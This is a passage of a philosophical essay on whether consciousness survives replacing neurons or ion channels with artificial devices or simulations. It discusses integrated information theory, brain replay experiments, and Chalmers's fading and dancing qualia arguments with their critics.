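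Godfrey-Smith similarly doubts that the reasons brains use both electrical and chemical signals explain why using both should feel like anything. Once nervous systems grew beyond a certain size, some alternation between the two may have been almost inevitable. Chemical broadcasts without targeted connections are slow, while direct electrical connections are fast but may be hard for an animal to rewire through experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks his own proposal does better because spreading activity resembles the unity of experience.

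Block has also raised the missing-effect objection. In an exchange with Michael Tye, he noted that transmitters seep slowly into the fluid around neurons and that many kinds of molecule pass directly between neurons through small junctions. He said a chip might not be able to simulate all this quickly in a small space. He then set these problems aside and assumed that a chip could match a neuron's inputs and outputs, because he thought even a match would leave open whether experience stayed the same.

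Block also doesn't insist on a particular substance. Introducing a 2026 interview with him, the physicist Sean Carroll says that for Block, different chemical reactions could support consciousness if they did the same sort of physiology, whereas Seth puts more emphasis on biology. So Block wants to preserve a type of process. An artificial potassium channel leaves that process intact, since the brain's chemical synapses still turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. The material objection is stronger against replacing a whole neuron, because far more goes on inside a neuron than inside a single protein.

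### Fields from mitochondria

Lane, Peng and Rodriguez (2024), in *What is a feeling?*, propose that feelings are electric and magnetic fields that come from membranes and reflect the state of the organism. Mitochondria are structures inside cells that make most of the cells' ATP by passing electrons along proteins in a folded inner membrane. Lane and colleagues argue that the first of these proteins, complex I, generates small magnetic fields, and that parallel folds in the membrane could amplify them. They calculate that the oscillating fields could reach hundreds of microtesla and influence voltage-gated channels 1 to 10 micrometres away, which might alter firing.

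They cite as support that volatile anaesthetics suppress complex I and act on single-celled organisms as well as on flies and people. This is suggestive, but suppressing complex I also disrupts a cell's energy supply, which could affect firing without any magnetic field being involved. And when an anaesthetic affects a single-celled organism, we can't tell whether it has removed a feeling or only stopped a movement.

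The strength of the fields also raises a problem. A hospital MRI scanner applies a steady field of 1.5 tesla or more, at least 5,000 times as strong as a field of 300 microtesla, and switches weaker fields on and off hundreds of times a second. Patients remain conscious, and most notice little beyond the noise and sometimes slight dizziness. Lane and colleagues could reply that the field's frequency and local pattern matter more than its strength, but they would then need to show that channels respond to those features and not to those of a scanner's field. They also predict that changes in the shape and orientation of the folds directly influence brain-wave recordings, which researchers could test.

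If they are right, an ion channel receives these fields as well as carrying current. A dynamic clamp measures the cell's voltage, so it would register any effect the fields had on that voltage through other channels. But it would miss any magnetic influence on the channel it replaced, because that channel's gates are now numbers in a microcontroller. An engineer could try to add a magnetic sensor, but it would have to sit within a few micrometres of the right mitochondria. Even then, copying the channel's response to the field would not be enough to produce a feeling under the theory, which equates the feeling with the field itself.

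## Physical copies, replayed activity and digital simulations

A dynamic clamp stores the state of the channel's gates as a number but injects a real current. In a computer simulation of a whole brain, the voltages and currents would be numbers too, and no charge would cross any membrane.

A simulated channel has no voltage across it and passes no current, so it does not literally play the electrical role that premise 2 requires. The computer's memory cells do have voltages, but these behave nothing like the membrane's. If the computer stores the membrane voltage in millivolts as an eight-digit binary number, using the common format for negative numbers and a charged capacitor for each 1, the pattern is 10111111 at −65 mV and 11000000 at −64 mV. When the simulated voltage rises by that one millivolt, six capacitors lose their charge and one becomes charged.

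Extending the hardware argument to simulations therefore requires a more abstract role that both numbers and currents can fill.

### Simulating a fire and lighting one

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation from a physical copy. On its account, a scientific model consists of some mathematics and two interpretations. One specifies which measurable property each variable stands for, and the other specifies which causal processes make the variables change. A system simulates a target, relative to a model, if its states map onto the model's mathematics. It duplicates the target if it also has the properties and processes specified in the model.

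The paper's example is a model of a forest fire. Each square of a grid holds 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree or 2 for a burning tree. At every step, unburned trees next to a burning one catch fire, and burning trees turn into empty ground. The numbers stand for the states of patches of forest, and the rules describe the spread of heat.

A computer that runs these rules simulates the fire, but nothing in it burns. Students could also follow the rules by lighting and removing candles on a large chessboard. The candles really burn, so they have the right property, but the fire spreads because the students decide to spread it. If the students instead lay out matches close enough to light one another, heat spreads the fire, and the matches duplicate a forest fire relative to this model.

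We can sort the devices from earlier sections in the same way:

| System | Voltage and current | What the gate variable n describes |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium channel | Real | Positions of protein gates |
| Memristor with matching equations | Real | Some other physical state, such as temperature |
| Dynamic clamp | Real | A stored number |
| Simulation on a laptop | Stored numbers | A stored number |

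The memristor and the dynamic clamp both duplicate the channel if the model includes only voltages and currents and leaves open what connects them, but neither does if n has to stand for the positions of protein gates. In that second case, the clamp is rather like the candles on the chessboard, since the current is real but a program sets how much of it flows. The laptop doesn't duplicate the channel under either model.

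The paper doesn't require anyone to write down a model of a thing in order to copy it, which is its reply to the objection that people can copy things without having any model in mind. If a bored student happens to arrange matches in the right way, they duplicate the fire just as well as a careful student's matches do. The paper adds that we already treat hearts this way. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a real one as a pump, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its tissue and anatomy but can't do its job.

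This works for hearts because we know whether we want a pump or a piece of tissue. We don't know which model describes the properties that matter for a mental property M.

### Memristors and digital chips

Perhaps mental properties depend on the brain's computations and not on its biology. The same computation can run on different media. For example, an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, can be built using voltages or magnets. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts either version as a duplicate of the other, relative to a model of the AND gate. For computations, then, it doesn't require a duplicate to have a particular physical property. It still requires some measurable quantity to vary in proportion to each variable in the model, and the parts to affect one another as the model describes.

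Analog chips that use memristors as synapses are candidates by this standard. In the simplest neural network models, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a memristor's resistance can change in proportion to such a weight. A machine of wooden levers, strings and pulleys also meets the standard. An ordinary digital chip fails it because the chip typically stores each value in 32 capacitors, whose charges don't follow the value, as in the step from −65 to −64 mV. The capacitors for two connected neurons are also in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones.

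This is a success for memristors only relative to very simple models. Relative to a detailed model of neurons and synapses, a duplicate would need features such as ion transport and synapses that respond to dopamine. Separate devices already have several of these features, but according to the paper, no existing machine comes close to having them all.

The demand for proportion is also questionable, since a digital calculator really does add, just as a slide rule really does multiply. The paper's defence is that a pattern of charges represents 0.93 only by convention. The same pattern would represent a different number under another coding scheme, whereas which of two objects is hotter doesn't depend on convention.

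Another objection is that the laptop contains virtual neurons with virtual voltages. Chalmers has argued that virtual objects really exist, but he accepts that virtual properties are not the physical properties they mirror, so a virtual voltage can't satisfy a model that specifies physical voltages. Any kind of property might implement a computation, so for computations the paper replies instead that philosophers dispute whether virtual events cause anything. It adds that a program's calculations don't determine what its virtual objects are, since the forest-fire program could also simulate an infection spreading through patients. This last point shouldn't trouble a functionalist, who thinks the pattern matters, not whether its units are called trees, patients or neurons.

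### Storms, kidneys and calculations

John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup similarly says that a kidney simulation on his computer, however accurate, would not urinate on his desk. Neither sees any more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious.

The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is still a calculation. A phone app that simulates a pocket calculator gives you the actual sum, and a program that simulates a chess player can really beat you.

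Each side has picked an example that suits it. Rain has to be water and a kidney has to remove waste from actual blood, whereas a calculation only has to get from the right inputs to the right results by the right steps. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like rain and kidney function or more like calculation, and each side assumes an answer when it chooses its example. The examples help explain a view, but they give an opponent no reason to adopt it.

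Kastrup's kidney example also does not count against physical devices. A dialysis machine contains no kidney cells, yet it cleans blood. A computer that simulated a kidney and used the results to control suitable pumps and filters could clean blood too. A dynamic clamp likewise uses a simulation's results to control physical equipment. If anything, the kidney example supports the contribution claim, because the device delivers what the rest of the system needs.

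In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma answer the simulated storm example differently. Simulated water can make a simulated body float and can dissolve simulated salt, so someone who objects that the computer stays dry is looking for the effect in the wrong place. This answer is harder to apply to pain. We can distinguish virtual wetness from the ordinary kind, but if a simulated pain hurts, it is a pain. We can't tell whether it hurts from the fact that it has all the right effects on a simulated body.

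### Same behaviour, different causes

Supporters of integrated information theory have a reason for thinking that consciousness is more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without producing wind or rain. They start from features they find in every experience, such as its unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another so that dividing the system would destroy some of its causes and effects. Integrated information measures how much would be lost.

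On this theory, systems that behave alike can differ in consciousness, as with the three counting networks described earlier. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes another example, in which Graham Findlay and colleagues modelled a simple computer simulating a small integrated network. The computer reproduced the network's function, but its own causal structure was fundamentally different. The theory's supporters can therefore treat a brain simulation very differently from a physical device wired like a brain. But they can't calculate the effect of replacing one potassium channel in a person, because the full calculation is feasible only for a handful of units.

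A small network from Kanai and Ma's paper shows how systems with the same behaviour can have different causal structures. It has two units, x and y, and receives an input u at each step. All three are either 0 or 1. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise. An observer sees only x. If x and y both start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, then x goes through the values 0, 0, 1, 0.

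The two units form a loop, because each affects the other. An engineer could unfold this loop by building a new pair of units for every step, with each pair passing its values only to the next. The unfolded circuit gives the same outputs for as many steps as it has pairs. So does a lookup table that lists the output for every possible sequence of inputs. A recording of the first run gives the right outputs only when the inputs are the same as in that run.

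| System | x for inputs 1, 0, 1 | x for inputs 0, 0, 1 | Does one part act as y throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Lookup table | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Recording | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | No |

Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned unfolding into an objection to integrated information theory in 2019. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

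1. Experimenters learn what people experience from what they say and do.
2. For any fixed network with loops, there is a one-way network that gives the same outputs.
3. The theory assigns no integrated information to a one-way network, however much the original had.
4. So swapping the networks would change the theory's verdict about consciousness without changing any evidence about it.

They conclude that the theory is either false or beyond the reach of science.

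Albantakis objects to the first step because healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while the one-way network would have nothing to check its reports against. The theory also predicts that, in these adults, changing the connections between certain neurons should change experience even if their firing stays the same, and that neurons that could fire but stay silent should contribute to experience. Experiments can test these predictions, and confirming them would be good evidence that the theory is right about human brains. But an experimenter can learn of a person's private check only through another report, which the one-way network would also give. To apply the theory to a machine, we would have to assume that what holds in brains also holds in machines.

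Hoel (2026) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that other theories face the same difficulty. If a theory's predictions differ for two systems with identical outputs, swapping one system for the other creates a mismatch between the predictions and the reports. If its predictions always follow the outputs, nothing could count against it, and it amounts to the claim that whatever acts conscious is conscious. This also applies to functionalist theories, because many programs can usually compute the same function. They face the first problem if their predictions depend on which program is running, and the second if they don't.

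Hoel's solution is to connect consciousness with continual learning. He cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed one-way network can't substitute for every network that keeps changing its own connections. In principle, a lookup table could still list the right response to every possible history of a person's life, but the universe doesn't contain nearly enough matter to build it. Hoel accepts that such substitutes may be impossible for humans, but he thinks they are possible for today's language models, which don't keep learning once deployed. He infers that those models are not conscious. This inference requires the true theory of consciousness to be testable. If it isn't, his argument shows only that we could never have scientific grounds for calling the models conscious.

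### Organisation that belongs to the system

Kanai and Ma agree with integrated information theory that consciousness must depend on something in the system itself and not on how an observer describes it. Someone with enough freedom to relabel a rock's successive states could match them to the steps of any calculation. Kanai and Ma therefore require that the states in the description make a difference to what the system does when someone interferes with it. They say such a system "intrinsically realises" the organisation described. A rock and a recording both fail this requirement, but a system can meet it without being made of the same material as a brain.

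The number n in a dynamic clamp appears to pass this test. If the squid's membrane is at −20 mV and an engineer changes the stored value from 0.318 to 0.5, the current jumps from 21 to 128 µA/cm², as it would if the gates had opened that far. At least for the clamp, this also answers the complaint that stored numbers mean something only by convention, because the clamp's electronics determine which current each stored pattern produces. In a simulation with no electrode, changing one stored value still changes others in a regular way, but only through the processor. Supporters of integrated information theory deny that this is the right kind of causal connection.

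The paper's main result is that if consciousness depends on intrinsic organisation of this kind, then anything that realises a brain's organisation has the brain's conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions, and they don't claim that any existing computer qualifies. Their demand that critics name what a simulation lacks is reasonable. But as the jade example suggests, someone who thinks the organisation is enough also has to explain why living tissue isn't necessary.

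The dispute with integrated information theory is partly about which units to examine. Its supporters usually examine a computer's hardware elements. Kanai and Ma reply that this choice is itself imposed from outside the system, and that combinations of elements might better describe the computer's own organisation. The theory also holds that a system is conscious at only one scale, the one with the most integrated information. Kanai and Ma allow several at once, so a computer could be conscious at the level of its program whatever its transistors are doing. But by the same reasoning, a human brain might support one experience at the level of neurons and another at the level of brain regions. Kanai and Ma say that a principle for choosing the scale could be added later.

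Hoel's problem still applies to their approach. They distinguish the loop from the unfolded circuit because a single part plays the role of y in the loop, and an experimenter can hold that part at 1 and watch what follows. They say the unfolding argument therefore does not count against their approach, since it shows only that the outputs match. But matching outputs are enough to raise Hoel's problem. If the two circuits were complicated enough to talk, they would say the same things, so their reports could not show whether the difference between them mattered to consciousness.

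### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine an experiment that keeps the brain's activity and removes its causes. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records the spikes of every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then repeat the activity in three steps, without relying on the light:

1. An amplifier forces each neuron's voltage to follow its recording, whatever signals the neuron receives. The neurons that control her hand fire as before, so she presses the button again.
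2. The experimenters block every synapse, using receptors that they have modified to respond to light. The amplifiers keep the neurons firing exactly as before.
3. Surgeons remove her visual cortex and keep it alive, and the replay continues in both pieces.

Further cuts would eventually leave single neurons scattered apart, all firing on schedule. Someone who thinks spikes cause consciousness has to either accept that the scattered neurons together see green or explain at which step the experience stops.

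Theories disagree about which step, if any, would end consciousness. If consciousness is an electromagnetic field, the third step is likely to disturb it, because moving the tissue changes the field. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is lost at the first step, because neurons controlled by the amplifiers can no longer affect one another. Other theories identify no obvious step at which it would be lost. For example, some researchers tie consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, but if feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, the replay makes those neurons fire too.

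The first step may remove less than Gidon and colleagues suppose. This kind of amplifier injects only enough current to correct the neuron's voltage. If every neuron starts in its original state and receives its original signals, most voltages will nearly match the recording without help. The amplifiers must stand in for the missing light and correct for noise, but most spikes still have their usual causes. However, a different signal would no longer have made any difference. In the second step, the synapses stop working, and the amplifiers must supply the current that the synapses used to supply. So a person who thinks that actual causes matter can say that the participant sees green in the first step but not in the second, without adding a special rule to avoid scattered minds. The answer is different under integrated information theory, where what would have happened under other conditions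 also matters.

Replay is like the recording of the two-unit loop and unlike dynamic clamp, which calculates its current from the neuron's present voltage. If the experimenters showed the participant a red light during the replay, her neurons would keep firing as they did for green. The amplifiers therefore don't play the neurons' roles, so if the replayed brain is unconscious, that isn't evidence against a device that does play its channel's role. If the replayed brain is conscious, the role matters less than the hardware argument assumes, because the right activity is enough for consciousness even when the neurons don't respond to each other or to the light.

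Gidon and colleagues point out that replay would work for other organs. Heart cells that contract on a recorded schedule pump blood, and a stomach that repeats its recorded movements and secretions digests food. They ask why the brain should be an exception. If consciousness is like digestion, there is some reason to think that the participant sees green. But consciousness may be more like calculation, and a film of a calculator shows the right sums without working anything out. In that case there is some reason to doubt that the participant sees green.

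They also call the experiment a decisive way to tell whether activity or cause and effect is the basis of consciousness, but it seems unlikely to settle the question, even with perfect equipment. The participant presses the button whether or not she sees anything, because the press is part of the replay. Asking her afterwards would not help much either, since the replayed firing would probably leave the same memories.

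Their suggestion about visual implants is more promising. Electrodes in the visual cortex can make blind people see shapes and even colours, so imposed firing in a small area can contribute to experience when the rest of the brain responds normally. If experience requires the stimulated neurons to affect one another, then controlling more and more of them should eventually worsen the patient's vision, and the patient, unlike the participant in the replay, could report the change. Researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as electrodes stimulating the wrong cells.

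### Analog and digital machines

Physical differences between machines could also matter if our experiences are built out of the tiny ones that panpsychists attribute to matter. Arvan and Maley argue in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* that digital machines may then be incapable of coherent experience.

On this definition, a representation is analog if it gets physically larger or smaller along with what it represents. The column in an old thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises, but nothing in a digital display grows when it changes from 72 to 73. Analog representations don't have to be continuous. A fuel gauge made of separate bars is analog, because less fuel means fewer bars.

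Brains seem to use a good deal of analog representation. As a sound gets louder, for example, neurons from the inner ear fire faster and the sound feels louder. Arvan and Maley infer that if tiny experiences go with fundamental quantities such as charge, a brain must produce an orderly experience by varying those quantities along with what it represents. They don't claim to know how the tiny experiences combine. A digital computer represents everything with the same two voltages, so they think its tiny experiences would only switch between two values. Its experience might be like the static on an old television even while it described a banana perfectly.

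Arvan and Maley go further than integrated information theory. Giulio Tononi, who developed that theory, and Koch allow that chips built on the brain's design principles might be conscious. Arvan and Maley think that even such a chip might not be conscious if it were digital.

Their best example doesn't clearly support such a strong conclusion. A louder sound makes a neuron fire more often, but each spike stays about the same size. A digital chip can also send more pulses per second for a louder sound, which is an analog representation by their own definition. If they excluded pulse rate because it is not a fundamental quantity like charge, they would have to exclude a neuron's firing rate too. They also mention changes in the shape of spikes and in the fields around neurons, which are harder to find in a digital chip, but there is less evidence that these vary with what a person feels.

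If they are right, two devices that do the same electrical job could contribute differently to a mind. A memristor stores the state of the channel it imitates as a physical quantity that rises and falls, while a dynamic clamp stores it as digits. For one potassium channel the difference may be slight, because the digits stay inside the microcontroller and the current that reaches the neuron rises and falls as the real channel's would.

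## From one replaced part to a whole replaced brain

A brain with one artificial potassium channel differs from an ordinary brain by a single protein, so the analogy between them is very close. A brain with no neurons left differs in material, chemistry and history from every brain we know to be conscious. An argument by analogy for the whole-system claim therefore has to rely on functional organisation alone, and we can't tell from familiar cases whether that is the resemblance that matters.

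Gradual replacement is supposed to fill this gap. If surgeons replace the parts one at a time, the two brains become the ends of a series in which neighbours hardly differ. Even if one replacement makes no difference to consciousness, it doesn't follow that a hundred billion replacements make none. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains will end up without one. Chalmers avoids this inference. He allows that experience might fade along the series, and argues that the people in the middle would then be in an unbelievable condition.

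### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they have the same fine-grained functional organisation and are in corresponding states. The second condition matters because your sleeping twin might share your organisation but not your experiences.

In his example, a person is watching a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache. Robot is an isomorph with a silicon chip in place of every neuron. To get from one to the other, surgeons start with a single chip, which converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, computes a response, and converts it back. Once two neighbouring neurons are chips, an ordinary digital connection can link them, so only the chips at the edge of the silicon region need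 to deal with chemistry. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot has no experience.
2. A series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot, and every brain in it has the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes from one brain to the next or fades gradually.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then wipe out a whole field of vivid experience.
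5. It is very unlikely to fade gradually, because a rational person in the middle would then be thoroughly wrong about their own experience.
6. So Robot very probably does have experience.

In support of the fourth step, Chalmers says that in all known fundamental laws one quantity depends continuously on another, and that any particular cut-off, such as the point at which 50 or 25 per cent of the brain is still neurons, would be arbitrary. If there were a cut-off, surgeons could also make the replacements within a neuron, so that swapping a few molecules would end the experience. Someone's consciousness might then depend on a single ion channel.

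The fifth step is central to the argument. It concerns the person in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Suppose that Joe sees faint pink where the original person saw bright red, and hears a distant rumble where she heard a roar. He has the same organisation as she had, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If making a judgement is a matter of how the brain functions, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. Unlike people whose experience fades as they fall asleep, Joe still functions like someone who is wide awake.

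In John Searle's version of the middle of the series, the patient realises she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could be this new, horrified thought. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips are thinking it.

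### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, it might see blue where the person sees red. The fading argument does not rule this out, because the people in the middle could see intermediate colours and still be right about how intense they are and which ones differ. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument:

1. Suppose that two isomorphs, one with neurons and one with chips, have clearly different colour experiences when they look at the same apple.
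2. Divide the series between them into ten stages. At least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, since ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.
3. Build the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two stages, install it as a backup in the head of the person at the earlier stage, and add a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of the brain.
4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience, say from red to blue.
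5. It doesn't change the brain's functional organisation, so the person doesn't start, exclaim or judge that anything has happened, however often the switch flips.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying full attention could miss such a change.
7. So the isomorphs very probably have the same experiences.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in an ordinary brain change constantly while its functions stay the same. If these changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own qualia might be changing now. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the finest physical details matter, but less so for someone who thinks living neurons matter, because ordinary turnover replaces protein with protein.

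Chalmers admits that the dancing argument has gaps. People might miss a tiny shift in shade, or a larger one at the edge of vision. The backup circuit has to run at the same speed as the original, so the argument doesn't directly apply to much faster or slower brains. The switch also can't control half the brain, since flipping it might then create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Mogensen notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers at first considered the dancing argument stronger but now prefers the fading one.

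### The scope of the conclusion

Chalmers argues that, under our laws of nature, having the right functional organisation is enough for having the experience. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. He accepts that we can conceive of a system with the same organisation but no consciousness, and leaves open whether one could exist in a world with different laws. The principle doesn't make experience the same thing as functional organisation, so even someone who thinks experience is something over and above the physical can accept it.

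The principle also covers only systems with the same fine-grained organisation, so it doesn't apply to the lookup table or the unfolded circuit described earlier, which match the loop only in their outputs.

### The perfect chip

Cao and Seth both give reasons to doubt that anything except a living neuron could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that this wouldn't make his principle false. If silicon can't reproduce a brain's organisation, no silicon brain is an isomorph, so the principle doesn't apply to silicon brains. He is right, but the whole-system claim is about brains built of devices, and the principle doesn't support that claim if no such brain could have the right organisation.

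Stipulating a perfect silicon neuron seems fair, though some critics suspect that it assumes what is in question. The stipulation describes only how the chip affects its neighbours, so an opponent can accept it and still deny that Robot is conscious. There is more reason to suspect a hidden assumption in Chalmers's description of Joe as rational and free of any malfunction, which he infers from Joe having the same functional organisation as a healthy person. Mogensen reports Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is failing completely. That sounds like a malfunction, and only someone who already thinks that functional organisation settles the matter would deny that it is one. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs firmer support, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone found it.

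### Being wrong about one's own experience

People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, but they insist that they can see. Chalmers sets aside cases of blindness denial because these patients no longer form beliefs normally, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

Critics answer that healthy people may also make large mistakes about their own experience. Some people say they experience a whole scene in detail at every moment, along with the hum of the room and the pressure of their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. If people's experiences don't differ this much, many of them are badly wrong about how rich their experience is. People can also miss large changes, such as a different person taking over a conversation after a brief interruption.

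These mistakes are less serious than Joe's, because people can often correct them by paying attention. But Joe could never correct his because the thought experiment holds fixed everything his introspection could use. Suppose an area at the front of the brain forms judgements about visual experience from signals it receives from the back. If surgeons change the back but keep those signals exactly the same, the front will form the same judgements whether or not the experience has changed.

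Chalmers treats the reliability of introspection as something we have learned from observation. But everyone we have observed has a brain made of living neurons, and we have no clear case in which someone's experience changed while their functioning stayed exactly the same. Like the jade sample that contained only jadeite, our evidence doesn't include the kind of case we want to know about, so the gradual replacement argument still depends on generalising from ordinary brains. This generalisation is less ambitious than the original analogy because it extends only to people who still have some of their neurons. It is fairly convincing when 1 per cent of the brain is silicon and much less so when 90 per cent is.

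### Losing experience suddenly

Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, questions the fourth step of the fading argument with the example of a vase hanging from a rope. If you cut the rope one fibre at a time, a single cut will eventually bring the vase down. Chalmers answers examples like this by saying that even when a small cause has a large effect, the effect passes through intermediate values, as the vase passes through every height on its way to the floor.

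Sebastián and Martínez proposed a mathematical example in 2024. As Mogensen describes it, the vividness of experience, H, changes according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. When L is −0.24, vividness can remain steady at about 0.77. When L falls to −0.26, the only steady value is zero, so a small loss of neurons takes the person from fairly vivid experience to none.

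Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think experience follows such an equation. He also points out that H still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that we can't say how long this takes without further assumptions. During that time the person would have faded experience without knowing it. But being wrong about one's experience for a tenth of a second is much less strange than being wrong for a whole basketball game, so the example still weakens the fading argument a little.

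### Borderline consciousness

Mogensen has a different reply, which requires neither sudden loss nor gradual fading. In his example, admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Partway through, there may be no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else.

Now suppose that Joe's experience of watching the game is a pattern of activity across many of his brain's neurons. As chips replace more neurons, the pattern is preserved, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity, and so less clear that Joe is having the experience. He never definitely has a fainter experience, so he is never both definitely conscious and wrong about what he is experiencing.

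Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, replacing one particular neuron would end Joe's experience while it was still vivid. Mogensen tries to make this less surprising with another analogy. Suppose you repeatedly write that a friend is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly with your pencil each time. The writing fades until it disappears, but the last legible sentence still describes bright yellow socks. Similarly, what an experience represents might stay vivid while the brain activity that carries it degrades.

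The order of replacement is a problem for this account. If surgeons replaced only the neurons that process vision, someone who thinks that experience requires neurons might expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing. Joe would then be badly wrong when he praised the uniforms. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the sights and sounds in an experience are conscious only because they are parts of the whole. If it is unclear whether the whole pattern is brain activity, then it is also unclear whether Joe hears anything. People blinded by brain damage don't pose the same problem, because their remaining neurons form a whole pattern without chips.

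Holism is controversial. In an earlier version of the paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen says he goes back and forth on whether he finds it believable. But rejecting it may not save the fading argument. One of the main reasons for rejecting holism is Victor Lamme's theory that local activity in the visual areas can be conscious by itself. People might not be able to report such activity, so if Lamme is right, they may often be unaware of features of their own experience.

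A defender of the fading argument can also deny that consciousness has borderline cases. It is hard to imagine that there is no fact about whether someone has a headache, and harder still to believe that whether someone has one depends on how much silicon a brain can contain and still count as a brain. Mogensen replies that consciousness presumably evolved in small steps from organisms that had none, so a sharp boundary would be surprising. He adds that anyone who thinks experience is a kind of brain activity should expect it to be as vague as brain activity.

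He shows that someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness can answer the fading argument, but this is not evidence that such a theory is true. His reply also does not affect the contribution claim in the simplest case, because the activity of a brain with one artificial potassium channel is clearly still brain activity.

### Noticing the switch

Bram van Heuveln, Eric Dietrich and Michiharu Oshima argued in 1998 that the dancing qualia argument rests on an equivocation. One possible confusion is between a change in experience and an experience of change. If an apple looks red and a second later looks blue, your experience has changed, but to notice the change you must remember how the apple looked and compare. In the thought experiment, memory and comparison work the same way whichever circuit is in control, so you will conclude that nothing has changed even if the colours you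 experience have.

A defender of the argument can reply that this is what makes the case so implausible, because experience and judgement would then have almost nothing to do with each other. Whether we find that absurd or only strange depends on how far we trust introspection in altered brains.

If chips produce no experience, flipping the switch might turn experience off instead of turning red into blue. Mogensen observes that nobody would be there to notice such a gap, and that ordinary consciousness may also consist of separate frames with gaps between them. But once the switch flipped back, the person would remember watching the game without interruption. If her experience had been off for a minute, she would be wrong about that whole minute.

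Aides doubts that the switch would go unnoticed. If brains are partly random, the neurons and their silicon copy will soon be in different states, even though they follow the same rules. He compares this to a program that makes a slightly different video each time it runs. Each video looks normal, but a viewer who saw frames alternating between two of them might easily notice something wrong. This is a good objection to the claim that the person couldn't notice anything. But switching between two living circuits would cause the same kind of mismatch, so noticing it wouldn't be evidence that silicon had changed anyone's qualia.

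### What the patient says

Chalmers thinks scientists could in principle carry out the switching experiment on him, but he sees no point because he already knows he would report a constant red. He concedes that this would not prove his principle, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a related Chip Test, in which doctors gradually replace parts of your brain while you introspect. You can infer that this type of chip supports consciousness if your experience stays as vivid as before, and that it doesn't if your experience declines.

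In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) argue that Schneider's tests have an "audience problem". The people who need such tests worry that a system with the wrong architecture could seem conscious without being so, and they should have the same worry about a system that passes.

If the chips match the neurons' functions perfectly, the patient will say that nothing has changed, whether or not the chips preserve experience. Her statement therefore gives a doubter no reason to change their mind. She may find her own introspection convincing, but Joe would be just as convinced by his.

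The test is more informative when the chips are imperfect. If a patient says that colours have become dull, the chips have changed how her brain functions. Her testimony can therefore show that a device fails to play the role that the hardware argument's second premise requires, but it can't show a doubter that playing the role is enough for experience, as the third premise requires.

### Fading as a prediction

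Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept the outcome that Chalmers finds implausible. They defend biological idealism, the view that experience is fundamental and that matter is how it appears from outside. On this view, an individual subject of experience must appear as a living body that continually produces and maintains itself. A chip can copy a neuron's signals, but it isn't part of this living process, so each replacement removes part of the subject.

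They suggest that the patient's thoughts might feel increasingly mechanical or foreign, as in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. Eventually the patient would stop having experiences, though their behaviour would remain perfect.

Bekkers and Ciaunica present the argument they are answering as a simple induction in which each replacement is too small to matter, which is the argument about the heap. Their prediction conflicts more directly with the fifth step of the fading argument, because their patient resembles the one Searle imagined. Their patient feels that her thoughts are foreign but says that everything is normal. Bekkers and Ciaunica still have to explain how she could have this new feeling when her brain is processing everything just as before.

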